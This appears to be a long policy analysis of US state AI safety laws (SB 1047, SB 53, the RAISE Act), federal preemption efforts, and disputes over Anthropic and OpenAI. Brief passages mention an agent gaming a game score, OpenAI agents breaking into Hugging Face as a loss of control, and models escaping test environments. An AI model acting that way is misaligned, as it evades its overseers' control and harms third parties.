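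Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047 while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation, Pluribus News reported. Chamber of Progress' campaign page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quoted an ally who called the bill a play for regulatory capture by big companies with closed models. That claim did not fit the opposition of Google, which was one of the biggest of those companies and a member of Chamber of Progress.

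### Model bills

Some groups also promoted laws of their own. The best known is the "right to compute". Montana adopted it in April 2025, and ALEC has a model bill for it. Under Montana's law, any government restriction on people's ability to own or lawfully use computing equipment must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest.

Preventing mass casualties is surely a compelling interest, so such a law would not automatically defeat a safety rule for frontier models. But a developer could challenge each required test or report in court as unnecessary. The law also restrains agencies and cities more than it restrains the legislature, which can override an ordinary statute by passing another.

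The American Innovators Network promised to help state lawmakers write model AI legislation. In the same statement, it said it would mobilize supporters in all 50 states to ask their senators for a temporary pause in state regulation.

### Advertising

In New York, the network appealed to voters. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that it had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Almost $60,000 of the advertising money went to Google ads, which appeared more than six million times. One lobbying firm promised in its contract to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which included recruiting local people to speak up and organizing online petitions.

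The American Innovators Network's petition, *Stop the RAISE Act*, warned that the bills could force early-stage startups to shut down. This was badly misleading about the RAISE Act, because the version the legislature had passed applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and very few early-stage startups have that much money.

These campaigns were small compared with what followed. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (October 2025) reported that a new group, Build American AI, would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring.

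### Pressure on governors

California's legislature has not overridden a veto in decades, so opponents of SB 1047 began lobbying Governor Newsom before the bill had passed. On August 22, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked him for a veto in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), calling the bill premature and saying it duplicated federal efforts. Eight groups, including NetChoice, R Street and the Chamber of Progress, published a similar request on August 28, the day the Assembly voted, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*. They complained that some of the bill's requirements went beyond even the European Union's AI Act.

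Newsom vetoed the bill, as the trade groups and think tanks wanted, but his veto message gives little evidence that their arguments persuaded him. Their campaign may still have made the veto politically easier.

### How SB 53 grew and shrank

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, began as a much smaller bill. In April 2025 it only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In July he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that an Assembly committee then added outside audits over the industry's objections. The law Newsom signed on September 29 does more than the bill Wiener introduced in January but less than the July version.

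There is unusually good evidence of why it shrank. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the committee's own staff, lists the cuts and attributes them to a wish "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were these:

- The bill no longer required independent audits, which were to start in 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
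- The full duties applied to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, up from $100 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers. A state department will only make recommendations to the legislature.
- Contractors lost the whistleblower protection that employees kept.
- Developers had to report some incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, only if someone was hurt.
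- Developers could send their assessments of models they use internally to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.

The source of each cut is much harder to identify. Wiener's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. He said Wiener had held talks with TechNet and that Anthropic had given technical help. When the newspaper asked who was responsible for particular edits, Wiener's office said it could not answer.

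A few changes have clearer origins. In a joint letter, CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA thanked Wiener for changing how much detail safety plans had to include. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state rules. The final law partly does this by letting a state office accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of California's.

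Those three trade groups objected to any threshold based on a developer's size, including the higher revenue threshold, because a small company could also build a dangerous model, as DeepSeek's success suggested. This was a serious argument, and Newsom's expert group had already made it. But it also meant that associations representing some of the largest technology companies were asking California to regulate their smaller competitors, which fits the charge of regulatory capture better than most of what safety advocates proposed.

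The three groups also wanted 60 days to correct violations before any penalty, fewer reports on internal use and no special whistleblower rules for AI, but the legislature passed the bill without these changes. The Chamber of Progress opposed it to the end, while Anthropic supported it. Meta, which GovTech had listed with OpenAI among the most vocal opponents, called the signed law "a positive step", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

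### How New York rewrote the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores introduced it in March 2025, and Andrew Gounardes sponsored it in the Senate. The industry's super PACs later opposed Bores when he ran for Congress. The table compares the original bill (New York State Assembly, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), the version both houses passed in June (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), and the final version (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

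| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Final, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | Not covered |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
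| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, for fewer kinds of incident |
| Maximum fine (first violation, later ones) | 5% and 15% of computing cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

A developer that had spent $1 billion on computing for its frontier models could have faced a first fine of $50 million under the March text and $10 million under the June text. The maximum first fine is now $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

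Little is publicly known about the first round of changes. Bores told Transformer that he had sent early drafts to the leading AI companies and that some replied in detail, so they may have shaped the text. But he said the venture capital groups that later spent most heavily against the bill had declined to suggest edits. Bores also dropped the original bill's whistleblower protections because his office thought New York's labor law already covered most of them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

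Governor Hochul sought the second round of changes to the bill. By August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a "lobbying blitz" for a veto, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025). Hochul instead proposed replacing almost the whole bill with the text of SB 53, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature soon passes another one to change it, a custom called chapter amendments. After reaching a compromise with the legislature, Hochul signed the original bill on December 19, 2025, and the replacement on March 27, 2026.

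The sponsors won back several provisions. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows, and must describe their safety measures "in detail". A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. But the shorter deadline matters less because the final text covers fewer thefts of model weights. The June text would have required a developer to report a theft if it showed an increased risk of serious harm. Under the final text, as in California, the developer must report it only if it leads to death or injury.

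Hochul said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Gounardes accused technology companies and venture capitalists of trying to write the state's AI safety rules themselves, Route Fifty reported. The timing fits his account, but Hochul could also have wanted to match California for its own sake.

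Whatever Hochul's motive was, some of the industry's influence is visible. The $500 million threshold, the $1 million fine and the requirement that someone be hurt were all concessions to SB 53's opponents, and Hochul brought them to New York when she used SB 53 as her base. The ban on unsafe releases probably disappeared because SB 53 had no such ban.

### Both laws in 2026

The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53. By that date, California must publish its first summary of the incidents developers have reported. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders have had little way to judge how well the system works.

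SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a loss of control, because there were no reports of physical injuries. The bill's July 2025 version, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had strengthened, also covered a loss of control that damaged property or cost someone money. New York's June text was broader still, and included a model acting on its own without a user's request if this showed an increased risk of serious harm.

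### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The opponents' best argument was against state regulation in general. A developer usually releases one model for the whole country and cannot train a separate one for each state. If fifty states set different definitions, deadlines and forms, the developer must either run fifty procedures or follow the strictest rule everywhere. If it follows the strictest rule, one state's legislators in effect make policy for people who cannot vote them out. *Startup News Digest 08/15/25* (2025), from Engine, a group that represents startups, added that conflicting and duplicate rules hurt young companies most.

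The number of bills makes this worry understandable. MultiState counted well over 1,000 AI bills in the states in 2025 and more than 100 new laws. But few of those laws concern frontier models. New York's other AI laws that year dealt with subjects such as companion chatbots, artificial performers in advertisements and software that landlords use to set rents. A startup that sells a companion chatbot could face a different rule in each state. This is awkward for Andreessen Horowitz because it wants government to regulate the use of AI rather than its development, and a patchwork of rules on use would hurt startups most.

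The laws on frontier models are much more alike. New York now uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53, and almost the same definition of catastrophic risk. In *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Cybersecurity Law Report expected the two states to have "largely converged". San Francisco Public Press counted only five companies big enough for SB 53's full requirements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

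A company could satisfy most of both laws by writing one safety plan in the detail New York requires and reporting every incident within 72 hours. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their ownership every two years and to pay a share of the new office's costs. California has its own whistleblower rules. These requirements add costs, but the costs are small for companies with revenue above $500 million, and complying with one state's law does not mean breaking the other's.

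New York's and California's laws are similar partly because opponents fought the RAISE Act, whose June version would have banned some releases that California allows. Even under that version, a company that met New York's standard could have met California's with little extra work, so the burden would have come more from New York's strictness than from any contradiction between the two states. The laws could diverge again, since New York's new office can require developers to report or publish more.

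## Should federal law override state AI laws?

Investors and trade groups that objected to different AI rules in each state wanted the federal government to replace them with a single set. Republican leaders tried twice in 2025 to override state AI laws through Congress and failed. That December, Trump ordered federal agencies to act against the laws by other means, and in 2026 members of both parties drafted bills that would replace state rules with federal ones.

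### One standard or many

Besides the cost of compliance, one argument for a single standard is that an epidemic or a cyberattack would not stop at a state border. Another is that the federal government has the intelligence agencies, weapons laboratories and classified information needed to judge whether a model could help cause either, while a state's department of financial services has none of these. Supporters also argued that a patchwork of state laws made it harder to compete with China, as Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

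The best argument for the states is that Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so a state law is often the only binding rule. States can also try different approaches and learn from them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls them "laboratories of democracy" for this reason. Colorado, for example, passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed it, and had repealed it by July 2026. If Congress had made the same mistake, it would have affected the whole country until Congress reversed it.

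The laboratory comparison works less well for frontier models, because one state's rule can change a model that the whole country uses.

Much depends on what would replace the state laws. Congress could override them with or without setting a federal rule, and someone who wants one national standard can consistently oppose overriding them without one. Congress could also set a floor that states may exceed, as it did with the minimum wage. Safety advocates would generally like a floor, but companies would gain little from one because they would still have to follow every stricter state law.

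### What each legal tool can do

A federal statute is the most powerful tool for overriding state AI laws. The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can displace a whole class of state laws at once, including future ones. But a statute has to pass both houses, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster.

Congress can also attach conditions to federal money. In 1984 it withheld a small part of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Supreme Court upheld this, and every state eventually set its drinking age at 21. But a state may refuse the money and keep its law. In 2012 the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funds, because that left them no real choice. Federal agencies can impose only the conditions that a statute allows.

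A lawsuit can defeat only one state law at a time, and only if that law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. Opponents of state AI laws often argue that the laws burden interstate commerce. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. A company therefore can't win just by showing that a California law changes what the company does in other states.

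An executive order is the weakest of these tools, because it does not displace a state law by itself.

### The ten-year moratorium in the House

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to Trump's tax and spending bill. They released the text late on a Sunday night and took it up in committee two days later, according to Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025). The moratorium would have barred states and cities from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It covered existing laws as well as new ones, and the committee proposed no federal rule to replace them.

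Republicans could pass a budget bill of this kind without Democrats because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But Senate rules exclude provisions from such bills if they have only an incidental effect on the budget. The committee gave the moratorium some connection to spending by placing it beside $500 million for modernizing the federal government's own computer systems with AI.

Before the vote, Republicans limited the moratorium to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws with criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The exemption would have let states keep jailing people who made illegal deepfakes. But it also gave states an odd incentive to threaten executives with prison instead of a fine, since that could have protected a law requiring companies to disclose their safety tests.

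The House passed the bill, including its moratorium on state AI regulation, on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Supporters said the moratorium would allow a uniform federal framework to replace roughly 1,000 state and city AI bills and laws, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. The vote is poor evidence that 215 members wanted the moratorium, because the bill also contained Trump's tax cuts and immigration measures, and Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it without knowing the moratorium was there.

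### The Senate rewrites the moratorium

Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, led the measure in the Senate. In June he rewrote the ban so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years if they wanted money from a $42 billion program to extend fast internet to places without it. This tied the moratorium more closely to the budget, and a state could in theory keep its laws by giving up the money.

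The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the budget rules, pressed Cruz to limit the condition to $500 million in new broadband funds. Democrats argued that his wording still put the original $42 billion at risk. Divided evenly, $500 million comes to $10 million a state. California, with an annual budget of more than $300 billion, could easily have refused that. But if states had risked losing their shares of the $42 billion, which averaged more than $800 million, many governors would have had to give in. Poor rural states would also have been under more pressure than California, whose laws worried the industry most.

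Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. But an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. This weakened the exemptions considerably, because a company could have argued in court that almost any costly child-safety rule was an undue burden.

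Child-safety groups and several populists rejected the compromise, and Blackburn withdrew from it the next day. She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced that he would not run again, cast the only no vote.

### How much opposition the vote showed

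The tally overstates opposition to the moratorium, since even Cruz voted to remove it. Once Blackburn had abandoned the compromise, the moratorium's supporters expected to lose, and voting to keep it would have angered governors and parents' groups without saving it.

Republicans held 53 seats, and Democrats and their allies held 47. Opponents therefore needed only four Republicans for a majority, and they already had Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Susan Collins of Maine. The result shows that they had found at least one more, or that Cruz thought they would. It is very weak evidence of how the other Republicans would have voted on a close question.

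Senators could also object to this moratorium and still want federal law to override state law. A ten-year ban on state AI laws with no federal standard is much harder to defend than a shorter one with safety requirements. The opposition was real, as the letter from 17 Republican governors had shown, but it was strongest against overriding state laws without replacing them.

### The defense bill

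Less than five months later, Republican leaders tried again. On November 17, news outlets reported that House leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption* by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Republicans were circulating language for it two days later, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump supported them, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard".

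Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. The bill also isn't subject to the budget rules that had forced Cruz to rewrite the moratorium. But it needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans needed votes from at least seven Democrats, and had not settled on a federal standard that might attract those votes.

State lawmakers, unions, parents, religious leaders and 36 attorneys general campaigned against adding preemption to the defense bill. In early December, Republican leaders left it out. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called it controversial and said "both sides are kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. He suggested the White House was working on a compromise that might let states keep regulating some areas of AI.

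Trump had also prepared an executive order. A draft had leaked on November 20, and the White House apparently paused it while Congress considered the defense bill, according to DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025). Trump signed the order on December 11.

### The December 2025 order

In the order, which the Federal Register published on December 16, Trump gave three reasons for acting against state laws. He wrote that a patchwork was hard for startups to follow, that some states forced companies to build ideological bias into models, and that some laws reached beyond state borders. He then gave federal agencies several tasks:

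- The attorney general had 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force that would do nothing but challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It also had to deny the listed states their leftover broadband money, meaning funds not needed to build networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states with such laws, or require a promise not to enforce them.
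- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make models alter truthful answers.

The FTC's task involved an unusual legal theory. Federal law forbids companies to deceive their customers. The theory is that if a state makes a company change a model's truthful answer, the state is ordering the company to deceive people, so federal law overrides the state's requirement. Trump's example was Colorado's anti-discrimination law, which he wrote might force models to produce false results. Even if courts accepted this theory, it would not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a company can publish a safety plan and report an incident without changing its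 model's answers.

The FCC's task threatened those laws more directly, since they mostly concern reporting and disclosure. But the commission regulates communications companies, and Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* argues that it has no authority to set such a standard for AI developers. The same article doubts that the Commerce Department can impose the broadband condition on its own, since Cruz had tried to get Congress to impose one. His bill would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

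The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress. The draft was not to override state laws on child safety, most state rules on data centers, or state laws governing a state's own use of AI. These exceptions addressed some objections from parents and governors, but they applied only to the draft law, not to the litigation task force.

Lawyers for business were skeptical too. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) found that the agencies' efforts were unlikely to have a legal basis for broad preemption, and advised companies to plan to keep following state laws. The firm represents large companies, most of which would have welcomed the opposite conclusion.

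### Missed deadlines and funding conditions

The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026. It was the only agency to meet the March 11 deadline, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally favors business and limited government.

The Commerce Department's delay in publishing its list of state laws also held up the broadband condition, which applied only to states with laws on the list, and the FCC's 90-day period, which began only once the list was out. Until then, states could not know whether SB 53 or a chatbot law put their broadband money at risk. The uncertainty may have made some legislators more cautious, though that effect would be hard to separate from ordinary lobbying.

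### The lawsuits

The task force's first known target was Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department asked to join the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

The Justice Department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, rather than the argument Trump had stressed most, about the burden of fifty different rules. Colorado's law required companies to prevent unintended discrimination, as when a hiring program that never considers race still rejects more applicants of one race than another. The department argued that companies could comply only by taking race and sex into account, and that the law unfairly exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.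 These arguments don't obviously apply to a law on catastrophic risk like SB 53, so even a complete victory in Colorado would have done little to threaten it.

Colorado repealed the law before any such victory. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure to repeal it, but the legislature had already postponed the law in August 2025, months before the order. In July 2026 the administration made a new proposal against state AI laws it considered ideological, and still used Colorado's law as an example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

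In August the Justice Department supported xAI in another case, a challenge to Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of real people. It filed a statement of its views, which the government can do without joining the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The filing was politically awkward because Republican governors had opposed the moratorium partly to protect state laws against sexual deepfakes.

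A third lawsuit by xAI matters more for frontier safety laws. In December 2025 the company challenged a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and xAI appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. SB 53 also requires companies to publish information they might prefer to keep private. If the appeals court decided that forcing a developer to describe its data violates free speech, a developer could try the same argument against having to publish a safety plan. The judge's refusal was only preliminary, but it was a good sign for California.

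States kept bringing their own cases. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A preemption law would have to settle whether states could still bring such cases. If Congress overrode only AI-specific laws, states could still sue under older laws on fraud and public safety.

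### The bargain Congress considered in 2026

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the main House proposal of the year. It would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In return, the states' defenders would get federal rules on catastrophic risk and a permanent basis in law for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

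The split between development and use resembles Andreessen Horowitz's slogan, but the firm wanted no special rules on development, while Obernolte and Trahan proposed federal ones. Many state laws on the use of AI would probably survive, but the state laws that safety advocates care about most are the most at risk. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could displace three state frontier laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that California and New York already had such laws and that the Illinois legislature had just passed a bill. Trahan's office said the draft would also override California's rule on training data, which xAI had so far failed to overturn in court.

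Groups representing industry, labor and civil society objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit that studies the law of advanced AI, called it the best attempt yet at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted Congress to override fewer state laws and give federal agencies somewhat stronger powers.

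On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements depend on a developer's size and include independent audits, which Wiener had to drop from SB 53. The bill also aims to set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A safety advocate could reasonably accept that trade if the audits were good and the federal government enforced them. But a later Congress or a hostile administration could weaken the federal rules while the states remained unable to replace them.

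Senators were discussing an even larger trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. That blocking power would go well beyond SB 53 and the final RAISE Act.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A week later, the 26 attorneys general asked Congress for federal rules that would leave state laws in place. This would give safety advocates both federal and state protections, but companies would get almost nothing in exchange for new federal duties.

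After the November elections, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members who wanted strict regulation would have to write a bill that could survive Trump's veto. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, hoped this would lead to a light federal law. It could also lead to no law, since overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, and Trump cannot get preemption through Congress without some Democratic votes. A stalemate would favor the states, because neither Congress nor the courts have displaced SB 53, and the RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless one of them acts first.

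## Was Anthropic seeking regulatory capture?

In October 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. His charge is easier to test than the general one because he named a company, and readers can check the charge against a particular law, SB 53. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support SB 53 before it passed, and the law has survived every federal attempt to displace state AI laws.

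### The exchange of October 2025

The quarrel began with a speech that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave at a conference in Berkeley and published on October 13 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom and, when the light goes on, finds that they are real creatures. He expected AI to go further than almost anyone thought, and said he was "deeply afraid" because developers grow these systems without fully understanding them.

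Clark's main example was a boat that OpenAI had trained in 2016 to get a high score in a racing video game. The boat never finished the race because it earned more points by going in circles, hitting the same target and setting itself on fire. He thought developers still had the same problem with language models, which were by then writing some of the code for their successors.

He said less about policy. He wanted the public to force companies to share data on jobs, monitor their products' effects on mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems. He said a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". A suspicious reader could take this as a plan to exploit panic, though the requirements he listed would have applied to companies like his own.

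Sacks quoted the essay in a post on X the next day. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. His colleague Sriram Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

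Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared the law's disclosures to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that modest rules now could prevent a restrictive reaction like the one against nuclear power, an industry Marc Andreessen had used as a warning against precaution.

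Sacks argued about Anthropic with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but their exchange had little to do with whether SB 53 hurt startups. Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in it. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks replied that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump, and that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed the reply.

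Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, addressed that question on October 21 in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also answered the related charge that Anthropic made "woke AI" by citing a study from the conservative Manhattan Institute that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its rivals' models. He mentioned a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon as evidence of good relations with the government, but within months that agreement became the subject of a much worse dispute.

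### Evidence for the charge

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it, and had given Scott Wiener's office technical help. The law also suited the company. McKay noted in *Anthropic backs California's New AI safety Bill, SB 53* that many frontier laboratories already published the kind of safety plan it would require. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was later the first major developer to explain how it would comply. This fits a strategy that a former congressional staffer had described to Wei and colleagues, in which a company asks the government to require what it already does. But the competitors that had to catch up were companies like xAI and Meta, not startups.

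Anthropic had also hired former Biden administration officials. Tarun Chhabra, its head of national security, had worked on technology for the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly had directed the AI Safety Institute. Amodei replied that every major AI company hires from both parties and that former senior Trump officials sat on Anthropic's advisory council. The company later helped fund Public First, a political network that backs candidates who favor stronger safeguards. The hires and the funding are good evidence that Anthropic wanted influence over AI policy, which it was fairly open about, but they are weak evidence about whether it wanted that influence to block competitors.

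Fear of AI may also be good for Anthropic's sales. A bank or hospital choosing between two similar models will probably prefer the one from the company with a reputation for caution, so warnings about dangerous AI can also serve as advertising. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. It is unknown how much of that growth came from its reputation for safety, and many customers wanted a model that was good at writing code. Anthropic can profit from its reputation without any new law, so the possible benefit to sales is more a reason to doubt its warnings than evidence of regulatory capture.

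Anthropic's position on China is open to a similar suspicion. Amodei wanted to stop American companies from selling advanced chips to China, and Chinese laboratories that need those chips compete with Anthropic.

### Evidence against it

Sacks's weakest argument was about startups. Anthropic was one of only five companies large enough to face SB 53's full requirements. Amodei said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue exemption. He told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition". Startups were also among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would have lost sales if the law had driven them out of business.

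Anthropic also wasn't mainly responsible for the number of state bills. Most of those bills had nothing to do with frontier models, and Wiener had introduced SB 53 eight months before Anthropic endorsed it. The company had been less supportive of stricter bills. Amodei told KQED that he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because he thought its precise tests would soon be out of date. In June 2025 Clark criticized New York's RAISE Act, partly because he feared its fines could hurt smaller companies. If Anthropic had wanted to burden its rivals with regulation, it should have preferred both bills to SB 53.

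Anthropic also opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which Amodei called "too blunt", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Amazon and Google were among Anthropic's largest investors, so opposing them took some independence. But it is weak evidence about motive, since a company that planned to use state laws against its rivals would also have opposed the moratorium.

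Costs that Anthropic accepted voluntarily are more informative, provided they were large. Complying with SB 53 was probably cheap for the company, and the maximum fine of $1 million is trivial compared with its $7 billion in revenue. Amodei said Anthropic had given up significant short-term revenue by refusing to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, but he did not say how much. Anthropic also wanted federal customers, so its quarrel with the White House was a risk. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that by December 4 Amodei was in Washington trying to repair the relationship.

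On this evidence, Anthropic favored a law that matched its own practices and may have gained a little from it. Sacks's larger claim, that Anthropic was using fear to shut out startups, does not fit that law.

### How to tell motive from effect

The motives of Anthropic's leaders, whether sincere fear of AI or hope of profit, don't determine whether SB 53 helps the company. Researchers could study the law's effect by checking whether business customers moved to Anthropic after every large developer had to publish its safety plan, or whether investors became less willing to fund companies approaching the $500 million threshold.

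Establishing the motive would require the drafts and messages Anthropic sent to Wiener's office, and records of what its executives said to each other about competitors. Without those, the best test is how the company behaves when a safety rule would hurt it more than its rivals. If Anthropic's models had escaped from test environments much more often than OpenAI's or Meta's, and it still supported a law requiring every company to publish full reports of such incidents, a profit motive would be hard to believe.

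### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Nonprofits that campaigned for AI safety came under pressure from OpenAI rather than the White House. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to give its business a more conventional corporate structure, which he said betrayed its charitable mission. A party to a lawsuit can subpoena documents from outsiders, and in 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several groups that had criticized it.

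The best-known recipient was Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, who had worked on SB 1047. On October 10, four days before Sacks's post, he wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had served him at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. It also requested all of Encode's documents and communications about SB 53, which the legislature was still debating when the deputy arrived.

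Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit, and that OpenAI reasonably wanted to know who was funding its opponents. Encode said it had no money from Musk. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said he would have told OpenAI the same if it had asked. Instead, he said, the company demanded a record of everyone his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

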